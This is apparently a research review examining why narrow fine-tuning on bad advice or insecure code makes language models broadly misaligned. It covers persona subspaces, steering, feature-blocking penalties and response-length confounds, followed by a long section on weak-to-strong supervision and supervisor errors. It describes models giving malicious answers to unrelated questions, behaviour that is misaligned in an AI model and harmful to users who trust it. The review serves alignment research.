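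All of these models also started from the same chat model, and the researchers calculated the direction after misalignment had appeared. Drake and Eberstadt found such a direction in the base version of Qwen2.5 and could read it with an AUC of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the direction existed before the model became a chat assistant. It may not come from human writing, since pretraining text can include the output of aligned models.

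The direction was only partly the same in the base and chat models. The cosine similarity between the two versions was about 0.80, but it fell to about 0.31 after correcting for the uneven spread of activations. Drake and Eberstadt also added a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. This produced slightly more misaligned answers than adding random directions did (2.8% compared with about 1.1%).

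### A persona subspace from the untouched model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more direct test, in which the researcher extracted the representation before any fine-tuning on bad data. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote neutral responses to prompts about medicine, finance, sports and code. The model then processed each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. The response was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

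For each subject, the researcher reduced these differences to a four-dimensional subspace, meaning a set of four independent directions and their combinations. The average overlap between subjects was

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{4}\left\lVert U_i^{\top}U_j\right\rVert_F^2$$

where $U_i$ contains four perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace for subject $i$, and the sum covers all six pairs of subjects. The value is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It came to 0.513, about 657 times the 0.00078 expected from random subspaces. Equivalent subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, because a formal tone looks much the same in any subject. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so the persona is not just a matter of style.

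#### Removal and injection

The researcher then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations throughout training. This reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace after the model had become misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weight updates from moving along the same subspace had almost no effect: the rate was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it.

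In the reverse test, adding the subspace to the untouched model's activations in increasing amounts raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, which was higher than the fine-tuned model's rate. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment.

Injection confirms that the untouched model can represent a broadly misaligned speaker. This isn't very surprising, since the subspace came from prompts that described a reckless writer, and adding it is much like using such a prompt. Removal is more informative, because fine-tuning didn't produce broad misalignment when this representation was unavailable. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, whose rate fell from about 90% to 0%. A model that can't represent a reckless adviser may be unable to give reckless advice on any subject. The experiment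 therefore doesn't show why training normally produces the broad behaviour instead of the narrow one.

A related experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, also reviewed in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, partly addresses this problem. They removed a persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code. This reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding behaviour. Removing a random direction instead reduced broad misalignment only to 4.4%.

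#### The first training step

To test whether the link to broad misalignment exists before training, the researcher calculated the effect of the very first update. The measure, $M$, is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus the log-probability of an aligned answer of similar length, on questions unrelated to the training data. For a dataset $D$ with training loss $L_D$, the first-step effect is

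$$R_D=\nabla M\cdot u_D,\qquad u_D=-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D)$$

where $u_D$ is the direction of the first update. A positive $R_D$ means that the update makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Insecure code had a larger effect than the educational control in 69% of 75 groups of questions, though the average difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. The first-step effect also forecast which questions would change most, correlating at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in $M$ at checkpoints up to 375 steps.

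The forecast is weaker evidence for the inference account than it first appears. Relative to the size of the update, ordinary chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. Scrambled insecure code, whose replies no longer matched the requests, had an even larger effect. Most of the forecast reflects how easily the answers to particular questions change under any training. Only the small difference between insecure and educational code depends on the intention behind the code, as the inference account requires.

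That difference did not appear in the models' written answers. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models. The study therefore didn't reproduce the behavioural contrast that the inference account is supposed to explain.

The researcher also tested a strong version of the inference account, which predicts that changing the model's persona would barely raise its loss. The loss should then be nearly flat along the persona directions in the weights, but it curved about seven times as sharply along them as along random directions. However, the persona directions came from models that were already misaligned, and the researcher didn't compare them with directions from harmless fine-tuning.

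#### The same amount of bad data over four subjects

In the test of breadth, the researcher spread a fixed amount of bad data, about 230,000 tokens, over medicine, finance, sports and code. One comparison combined four adapters that had each trained separately on a quarter of the data. Another used harmless data spread over the same subjects. The main measure was the increase in the log-probability of misaligned answers, in natural-log units called nats:

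| Training | Increase for misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Bad data on four subjects together | 128.2 nats |
| Four separately trained adapters, combined | 115.6 nats |
| Harmless data on four subjects together | 115.2 nats |

Training on the four subjects together therefore had an extra effect of about 13 nats, in the direction the inference account predicts. But harmless data produced about 90% of the total increase, so most of it did not come from inferring a bad author. The result also depends on the measure. When the researcher took the change in aligned answers into account, the effect of training on the subjects together was about 9 nats smaller than that of the combined adapters, though still about 6 nats larger than that of harmless data.

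The written answers are inconclusive. The four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject, but this difference could be due to chance. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%. Harmless data produced a rate of only 1.0%, which does show that variety alone doesn't cause broad misalignment.

All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter chat model. The persona subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning, but it could have formed when developers turned the base model into an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites separate work that extracted persona directions early in pretraining and used them to steer the finished model. That work didn't include fine-tuning on bad data, so it doesn't show whether emergent misalignment uses the same directions.

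### Blocking features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent broad misalignment without preventing the narrow behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty:

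$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,z_k^0-z_k)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model. The penalty applies only when a harmful feature in $K^+$ rises or a protective feature in $K^-$ falls, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalizing features selected using financial advice also reduced misalignment in other subjects. Across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and the narrow behaviour by only about 4%, so the model could learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned. At high penalty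 strengths, the average reduction in misalignment reached about 95%. Penalizing random features, or just those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

With more passes through the training data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first considered whether later layers had learned to work around the blocked features, which were in layer 20, but misalignment still returned when they froze those later layers. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model did eliminate misalignment, which suggests that the model had found another way to represent it at or before that layer. They then found new features in layer 20 that could steer misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 features kept the rate of misalignment lower.

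So the chosen features are important early in training, but other features can also produce broad misalignment. The salience explanation could still hold if the old and new features belong to the same concept, but no failure of blocking can count against it if every feature that later produces misalignment is counted as part of that concept. In the persona-subspace experiment, misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data, but that intervention removed a whole subspace from the activations and also prevented the narrow behaviour.

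Steering during training can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the persona direction while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held across three training runs. Steering with random directions didn't increase it. Pushing activations away from a direction differs from removing the direction, because pushing can drive the activations past zero and give training something to compensate for. This result is compatible with a causal role for the persona direction, but the direction's effect depends on how researchers intervene.

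### Changing what the model sees in pretraining

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) varied how familiar the bad behaviour was before fine-tuning, which none of these experiments did. It used an artificial language and a small network trained from scratch. Each prompt contained a task label and a sequence of items, and each task had two valid answers, such as the last item or the first. The researchers called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither was harmful.

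They pretrained models on different shares of examples that used the misaligned answer, from 32.5% to 100%. They then trained every model to give the aligned answer in all settings. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on the misaligned answer for one task in one domain and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in other settings.

For an easy task, the misalignment rate in other settings stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the share. For a hard task, it rose from about 7% to about 15% as the share increased. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the setting where fine-tuning took place, so the increase wasn't just because fine-tuning worked better in that setting.

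If exposure in pretraining makes a behaviour more salient, the results on the hard task support the salience explanation. The results on the easy task are harder to interpret, because even the lowest share may have been enough for the model to learn both answers well, in which case more exposure would add little. Every model in the experiment had some exposure to the misaligned answer, so the results don't show whether broad misalignment requires such exposure. They also cover only two tasks, and nobody has repeated the experiment with natural language at scale.

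The artificial language also helps test the persona interpretation. In a similar set of artificial tasks, Askin and colleagues reduced aligned answers from 96% to 23% by adding a single direction to the aligned model's activations. This model had never processed a story or a conversation, so a direction that steers a model between two kinds of behaviour need not represent a character. The result still fits a broader version of the salience explanation, in which fine-tuning brings out any familiar alternative behaviour.

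In their experiments on ordinary chat models, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same subject. This raises another difficulty, because a general change in the speaker's character should affect all tasks, although some tasks leave less room for a harmful but coherent answer.

### Response length and unstable internal signatures

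In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, as expected, and then recovered after only 40 safe examples. More surprisingly, it stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again.

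The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. Response length therefore explains the apparent immunity but not the initial misalignment, which the researchers reproduced. They also conclude that rapid recovery depends heavily on the training data. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's 120-example recovery, since a quick return to aligned answers may partly depend on superficial features of the new examples.

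Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of the change inside the model. Earlier work had reported that a LoRA adapter's direction turns abruptly at about the time misalignment appears. They saw one such turn early in training, but it didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers, and it didn't recur in later rounds. They concluded that evidence for stable internal signatures is limited.

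This is good reason to doubt that an abrupt turn in the adapter is a reliable warning sign. It is weaker evidence about persona features, because the researchers tracked changes in adapter weights and did not measure or alter the model's activations. The cosine of 0.04 showed that weight updates and activations can point in very different directions even when both are involved in misalignment. The steering and removal experiments don't depend on an abrupt turn during training. They could still be sensitive to response length, though, and the random-direction controls don't rule that out when every model trains on the same examples.

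## Overlap between easy and hard patterns in the data

The salience explanation places the cause of weak-to-strong generalization inside the strong model, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) places it in the training data. According to the paper, the strong model's gain depends on overlap density, the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use.

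### How the student learns the hard pattern

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. The easy pattern might be blunt words such as "wonderful" and "awful", and the hard pattern might be what the reviewer implies. The review "Wonderful, and I'm going again on Friday" contains both patterns, while "I'm going again on Friday" contains only the hard one. A supervisor that relies on blunt words labels the first review correctly but has to guess at the second. From the first review and its correct label, the student learns that planning a second visit suggests a favourable review, and it can then classify the second review.

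Shin and colleagues sort examples into easy-only, hard-only and overlap, and ignore examples with neither pattern. The supervisor has a low error rate, $\varepsilon_1$, wherever the easy pattern is present, and a much higher one, $\varepsilon_2$, on hard-only examples. Here is a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews in which $\varepsilon_1$ is 10% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 50%:

| Group | Reviews | Supervisor's mistakes | Student's mistakes |
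| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy-only | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Overlap | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard-only | 300 | 150 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 115 |

The last column assumes that the student lowers its error rate on hard-only reviews to 15% and has the same error rate as its supervisor elsewhere. The supervisor is then right 78% of the time and the student 88.5%, with the whole gain coming from hard-only reviews. If the strong ceiling is 95%, the PGR is about 62%.

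The student can learn the hard pattern because it usually agrees with the labels. If the hard pattern always points to the right answer, it agrees with the label in 270 of the 300 overlap reviews and disagrees in 30, a surplus of 240. In the 300 hard-only reviews, the supervisor is guessing, so agreements and disagreements roughly cancel, typically leaving an imbalance of about 17 by chance. Almost all the useful information about the hard pattern therefore comes from the overlap reviews. Shin and colleagues conclude that the number of overlap examples, not the size of the whole dataset, determines how well the student can learn the hard pattern.

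If 270 of the overlap reviews are replaced with easy-only ones, the supervisor still makes 220 mistakes, because its error rate is the same in both groups. But the surplus in favour of the hard pattern falls from 240 to 24, which is not much more than the imbalance expected by chance. Two datasets can therefore have equally accurate supervisors and very different PGRs.

### Expansion and the error bound

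The theory behind this account comes from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). In this theory, each example has neighbours, which are similar examples such as paraphrases of the same text. A student is robust on an example if it gives nearly all of that example's neighbours the same answer. If many wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student can't easily fit the correct labels without also correcting some of the wrong ones.

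The required property is called expansion. For two sets of examples $A$ and $B$, $(c,q)$-expansion means that

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid A)>c\,P(U\mid B)\quad\text{whenever } U\subset B \text{ and } P(U\mid B)>q$$

where $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of examples in $U$. If $c$ is 0.8, for instance, any half of $B$ has neighbours that make up more than 40% of $A$. The number $q$ exempts very small subsets.

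Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review favourable if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible" and unfavourable if the reverse was true, and left ties unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4.

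For unfavourable reviews, the estimated expansion was 0.85. The rule mislabelled 11% of the reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled at most 4% in five training runs. For favourable reviews, the estimated expansion was only 0.50, and the student's worst error rate was 35%, slightly above the rule's 33%. The theoretical bounds on the student's error, 5% for unfavourable reviews and 37% for favourable ones, correctly indicated which class would improve. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset with two classes, and the expansion figures are only estimates from a heuristic search.

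Shin and colleagues apply the same idea to two particular sets. $B$ contains the overlap examples that the supervisor labelled correctly, and $A$ contains the hard-only examples that it labelled wrongly. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes expansion between these sets and a student that mostly agrees with the supervisor on overlap examples. In simplified notation, it states that within each class

$$e_H\le d_H+\varepsilon_2-2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1-d_O-r)$$

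Here $e_H$ is the student's error rate on hard-only examples, and $d_H$ is how often it disagrees with the supervisor's labels there. $d_O$ is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor on the correctly labelled overlap examples, and $r$ is the share of those examples on which the student isn't robust.

The first two terms alone give an upper limit on the student's error. If the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard-only examples and the student disagrees with it on 30%, the student is wrong on at most 70%. The last term subtracts the student's corrections of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student is right and robust on an overlap example, it gives the same answer on neighbouring hard-only examples, including ones that the supervisor got wrong. Expansion guarantees that this corrects at least a share $c(1-d_O-r)$ of the supervisor's mistakes.

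The factor of 2 appears because each correction removes one of the supervisor's mistakes and leaves the student with one fewer disagreement that could be a new mistake. With $c=0.8$ and $d_O=r=0.05$, the student corrects the supervisor on at least 28.8% of all hard-only examples and makes new mistakes on at most 1.2%, so its error rate is at most 12.4%, compared with the supervisor's 40%.

Overlap density doesn't appear in the bound, which depends on agreement on overlap examples and on how well those examples connect to the hard-only ones. The bound would be the same for a dataset with 5% overlap as for one with 50%, if the other quantities were equal. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a commentary that comes with a toolkit implementing the method, nevertheless interprets the theorem as proof that overlap density limits the student's performance. In practice, more overlap examples should help the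 student learn the hard pattern, but the theorem assumes that the student learns it.

Awano and Suzuki make a similar point when they class both theories as abstract frameworks that don't analyse gradient-based training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* fills part of this gap for a small network that starts from random weights. Each input contains two signals plus noise, and the signals can be both easy, both hard or one of each. When data are scarce, the student's success depends on whether

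$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

is above or below a constant threshold. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $p_b$ is the share with both kinds of signal, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ is the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma_p$ is the noise level and $d$ is the input dimension. Since the share is squared, halving it means that the student needs four times as many examples.

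The proof also requires overlap examples to outnumber hard-only ones by a large constant factor, although the simulations succeeded when each made up 30% of the data. With 75 training examples, the student stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy of about 85%, and with 2,000 it did clearly better. With 20,000 it was almost perfect early in training, but further training reduced this gain. Results on altered images of handwritten digits followed the same general pattern but varied too much between runs to show it clearly.

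Since this student has no pretraining, overlap can produce weak-to-strong generalization without salience, at least in a network this simple.

### Finding overlap and choosing data

Real datasets don't come with easy and hard patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues developed a procedure to detect overlap in two steps.

1. **Separate out the hard-only examples.** The procedure measures how confident the supervisor is in each of its labels. It treats low-confidence examples as hard-only, since the supervisor presumably found no easy pattern in them.
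2. **Look for hard patterns among the rest.** The procedure compares each remaining example with the hard-only ones and records its closest match. A close match suggests that the example contains the hard pattern as well as the easy one, so the procedure classes it as overlap. It classes the others as easy-only.

Both steps set the cutoff with a statistical method that detects abrupt changes in a sorted list. Similarity is the absolute inner product of the two examples' vectors in the theory, and their absolute cosine similarity in the experiments on real data. If the data follow a simple Gaussian model, overlap examples score higher on average by the squared length of the hard pattern's mean vector. More noise or more dimensions make the two groups harder to tell apart.

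The second step distinguishes this procedure from ordinary confidence filtering, which would keep many easy-only examples. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that filtering for better weak labels also lowers the quality of the remaining questions and may make the student generalize worse to hard questions.

Shin and colleagues also use detected overlap to choose between sources of unlabelled data. Their algorithm takes a batch from each source, estimates its overlap density, and then repeatedly samples from the source $s$ with the highest score:

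$$\text{estimated density}(s)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n(s)}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n(s)$ is how many times the algorithm has already sampled from $s$. The second term favours sources that the algorithm has rarely tried, in case the early estimates were misleading.

To test the algorithm, the researchers split each dataset into one source with 90% overlap and another with 10%, and ran it for 25 rounds. If its density estimates were exact, it would take about 21 of the 25 batches from the 90% source, so the training data would contain about 77% overlap, compared with about 50% if it sampled both sources equally. The algorithm improved the student's accuracy over random sampling on some datasets, including Amazon product reviews, but the researchers say they don't always expect a gain. In an earlier workshop version, Shin, Cooper and colleagues reported a 2.4-point improvement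 on one benchmark dataset.

This test favours the algorithm because the researchers used their detection procedure both to create the two sources and to tell them apart. It doesn't show that naturally occurring sources differ enough in overlap for the algorithm to be useful.

### Experiments with different amounts of overlap

In the language-model experiments, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. The student was a linear probe on Llama's activations, so training didn't change Llama. For each of 19 classification datasets, Shin and colleagues built training sets in which the share of detected overlap examples ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained a student on each.

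They repeated the experiment on nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark in which simple rules provide the labels. The supervisor was Snorkel, a model that combines the rules' votes, and the student was a four-layer neural network.

In general, the student's accuracy rose with the overlap share. The researchers describe three regimes:

- With low overlap, the student does worse than its supervisor.
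- With medium overlap, it matches its supervisor or does slightly better.
- With high overlap, it approaches the strong ceiling.

The regimes are less informative than they look, because they depend partly on how noisy overlap detection is and have no numerical boundaries. A student could fail because there is too little overlap or because the overlap is poorly detected. Distinguishing these causes requires an independent measure of overlap, just as salience needs one.

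Raising the overlap share can also leave very little training data. In PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that use similar words but may differ in meaning, the procedure found an average of 663 overlap examples among 5,000, so a training set made up entirely of overlap could have only about that many. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) mentions this shrinkage in describing the low-overlap regime. Within each dataset, the training set was the same size at every overlap share, so size does not explain the trend with overlap. However, a student trained only on overlap examples can still do worse than one trained on the full dataset.

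Label accuracy is a more serious confounder. Overlap examples replace a mixture of easy-only and hard-only examples, and the supervisor has low confidence in its labels for the hard-only ones. In the Anthropic dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, the procedure found about 2,729 hard-only examples and just 296 easy-only ones, so a random sample without overlap would be about 90% hard-only. Going from 0% to 100% overlap in this dataset mostly replaces low-confidence labels with higher-confidence ones, and the student might improve simply because more of its labels are right.

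To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare overlap examples with the same number of equally well-labelled easy-only examples. Shin and colleagues did something close to this with artificial data. They drew examples from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, used logistic regression for both the supervisor and the student, and set the hard features to zero for the supervisor. They then trained the student only on overlap examples, adding five at a time.

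At first the student did worse than its supervisor, even on easy-only examples, which the researchers attribute to noise in its training labels. As they added overlap examples, the student's accuracy on easy-only examples approached the supervisor's. The largest gains over the supervisor were on hard-only examples, as the account predicts. Adding easy-only examples instead didn't improve accuracy on hard-only examples. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy.

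These controls support the mechanism in cases where the researchers know exactly which patterns each example contains. The researchers also tested errors in detecting overlap. Mistaking hard-only examples for overlap greatly increased the amount of overlap data needed. Mistaking easy-only examples for overlap did little harm at low rates, but at rates of 30% or more, the student relied too heavily on the easy pattern.

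The natural datasets lack such a control, so the language-model results fit the overlap account but don't rule out better labels as the cause. No independent group appears to have repeated the 19-dataset experiment. *The Overlap Paradigm* provides code that would make this easier, but reports no new results. It also says that too much overlap might be harmful, because if hard patterns almost always appear with easy ones, the student may learn to depend on the combination and pass on the supervisor's biases.

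### Which model's representation defines overlap

Overlap depends on the models as well as the data. A pattern counts as hard when the strong model can use it and the weak one can't, so the same dataset can have a different overlap density for a different pair of models. The detection procedure also depends on the models, because Shin and colleagues computed similarity from neural networks' last-layer activations, which gave a clearer signal than the raw inputs.

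The paper doesn't specify whether the activations in the language-model experiments came from Qwen or Llama. In the WRENCH experiments, the supervisor only combines the votes of rules and has no neural activations, so the activations presumably came from the student. A related experiment in the appendix used a four-layer network trained on the weak labels.

If the activations came from Llama, the results can't cleanly separate overlap from salience. The procedure would select confidently labelled examples that lie close to hard-only ones in the student's own representation. A linear probe trained on those examples should also work on the hard-only ones, partly because they are close. The overlap measure would then partly reflect salience, in the sense of how easily a linear probe can read a pattern from the representation. A well-organized representation could produce both high detected overlap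 and a successful student.

If the activations came from Qwen, their similarity could reveal the hard pattern only if Qwen represented that pattern but couldn't use it for its labels. This is possible, since a probe can often extract more information from a model than its answers contain, but it departs from the theory, which assumes that the supervisor has no access to the hard pattern.

Shin and colleagues have some evidence that overlap doesn't depend only on one model's representation. They repeated the WRENCH experiments with raw inputs instead of activations, and with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, as the student. The results were noisier, but the student still tended to improve as overlap increased. They found a similar trend when they used the four-layer network to detect overlap and trained XGBoost on the selected examples. They infer that overlap is a latent property of the data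 that carries over between models.

That conclusion is plausible for the datasets they tested, but they didn't test whether overlap transfers between language models. Selecting examples with a third language model, unrelated to Qwen or Llama, would better test whether overlap is independent of the student's representation.

The film-review example shows how much the representation can matter even when the data don't change. A student that only counts words can fit the supervisor's rule perfectly, and learn nothing new, by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and no other words. Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student was trained on labels from the same rule and beat it on unfavourable reviews. Among reviews the rule didn't label, the student got at most 16% of unfavourable and 29% of favourable ones wrong. Expansion also depends on the representation, because neighbours can be defined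 by their distance in it.

Other theories explain weak-to-strong generalization mainly by the models' representations. Xue (2025) relates the gap between the student and the strong ceiling to the overlap between what the strong model represents well and what the weak model doesn't. This overlap is between representations, not between patterns in an example. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies training data with misleading correlations and derives a gain that depends partly on how similarly the supervisor and the student represent the groups behind those correlations.

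Overlap and salience are different. Overlap determines which weak labels carry information about the hard pattern, while the student's representation affects how easily it can learn that pattern and apply it elsewhere. A highly salient pattern might need very few overlap examples. A student could still learn a pattern that isn't salient at all if it had many such examples, but the language-model experiments can't test this because a linear probe can use only what is already in Llama's activations.

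### Why the account doesn't cover emergent misalignment

As it stands, the overlap account doesn't apply to emergent misalignment. It explains how a student corrects a weaker model's mistakes, but the insecure-code experiments have no weaker model and no mistaken labels. It also concerns patterns in an input that help a model choose the right label. A question about what to do when bored contains no malicious pattern, so any malice is in the model's answer. Shin and colleagues tested only classification, and their conference poster lists generative tasks as future work.

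An extended account would have to treat each request and its reply as one example. Insecure code could then be the easy pattern and malicious intent the hard one, with both present in every training example. The educational control would fit this account, because it removes the malicious intent but keeps the insecure code. Training could teach the model both patterns, and the model could express malice in answers that contain no code.

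The last step is the difficult one. In the weak-to-strong case, the student applies the hard pattern it learned from overlap examples to similar hard-only ones. The misaligned model would have to extend malice from a request for a file-copying function to a question about boredom. These prompts aren't paraphrases and don't share a subject. They might be close together in a representation organized by the speaker's character, but then the extended account would take its most important assumption from the salience explanation.

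Much smaller changes in the data can prevent weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs altered by effects such as blur and noise. The student did worse than the weak model on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. An account of emergent misalignment based on overlap would therefore need to explain why malice spreads to such different prompts. It would also need a way to measure the malicious pattern and the similarity between prompts before fine-tuning, because otherwise the spread of misalignment could itself be taken as evidence that the prompts were similar.

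## The structure of the supervisor's errors

How much a student can learn from its supervisor's correct labels depends partly on overlap in the data, but the wrong labels matter too. According to the error-structure explanation, a student beats its supervisor when it learns from the correct labels without copying the mistakes, so two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students.

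Suppose a supervisor labels 800 plain film reviews and 200 sarcastic ones, and gets 80% of the 1,000 labels right. The student can recognize both kinds of review, and for each kind it learns the rule that best fits the labels.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Wrong labels, plain | Wrong labels, sarcastic | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 160 | 40 | 100% |
| Systematic | 0 | 200 | 80% |

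When the mistakes are random, 80% of the labels in each group match the reviewer's real opinion, so the student fits the labels best by reporting that opinion. When the supervisor takes every sarcastic review literally, the student fits the labels best by taking those reviews literally too. It then matches every label and is no more accurate than the supervisor.

Whether the supervisor's mistakes count as random depends on the student. If the supervisor were wrong on every review with a prime number of words, a student that doesn't track word counts couldn't copy the pattern, and the mistakes would have the same effect as random noise.

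### Overfitting to weak labels

A student can overfit to weak labels without seeing any example twice, because it can learn the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorize individual examples. Burns and colleagues found this in reward modelling, where students made a single pass through the data. The student's accuracy against the correct labels typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the pass.

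The researchers then measured each student at the point in training when it scored best against correct labels. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and by about 15 on language tasks. On language tasks, PGR was also about 10 points higher than when training stopped at the student's best match to the weak labels on held-out examples. Choosing the stopping point with correct labels isn't a usable method, since anyone with enough of them wouldn't need a weak supervisor. Choosing the highest point on a noisy curve also slightly overstates the student's true accuracy.

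Agreement between student and supervisor also shows copying. With plain fine-tuning, it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which on a two-way task means the student shared more of the supervisor's mistakes than it made new ones. For instance, if a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions, a student that agrees with it on 80 might share 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. The student would then have copied 15 mistakes, corrected 15 and made 5 new ones.

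Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They cite earlier work that found it surprisingly hard to make one model reproduce another's predictions, even when the first model had the capacity to do so.

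However, students that copy their supervisor less aren't always more accurate. On chess puzzles, overall agreement with the supervisor also fell as students grew, but accuracy barely changed when the supervisor was one of the smallest models.

### Changing the mistakes but not the accuracy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the mistakes directly. They trained linear probes on one model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first $k$ features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels much more often than those labels were correct.

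The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

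The student's activations and the correct answers were the same in all three versions, so the task was equally readable in each. The task's salience therefore can't explain why the results differed, and it can't be enough for success by itself, at least in this setting. The students in the paper's other probe experiments did improve on their supervisors, but those supervisors were probes on a different, smaller model, so the students may not have been able to reproduce their mistakes.

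For full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. Depending on the set, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples where the strong ceiling was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students overfitted much faster with errors on the longest prompts than with a real supervisor's errors, but they often kept improving throughout training with random errors.

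In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the model what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the added confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, but the uncertainty was about 11 points, so even that small gain may not be real.

These mistakes were artificial. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the mistakes of real supervisors, using four small models and three larger ones on 15 of the same language tasks. Before weak-to-strong training, they measured how similar each supervisor's answers were to the student's:

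$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the models' output probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of two-way questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

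Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of -0.85 between similarity and gain. This weakened to -0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so much of the original correlation came from that gap. The remaining correlation is still useful evidence because the researchers measured similarity before training, which avoids circularity. But their similarity measure, $\kappa$, measures whether a student already makes its supervisor's mistakes, not how easily it could learn them.

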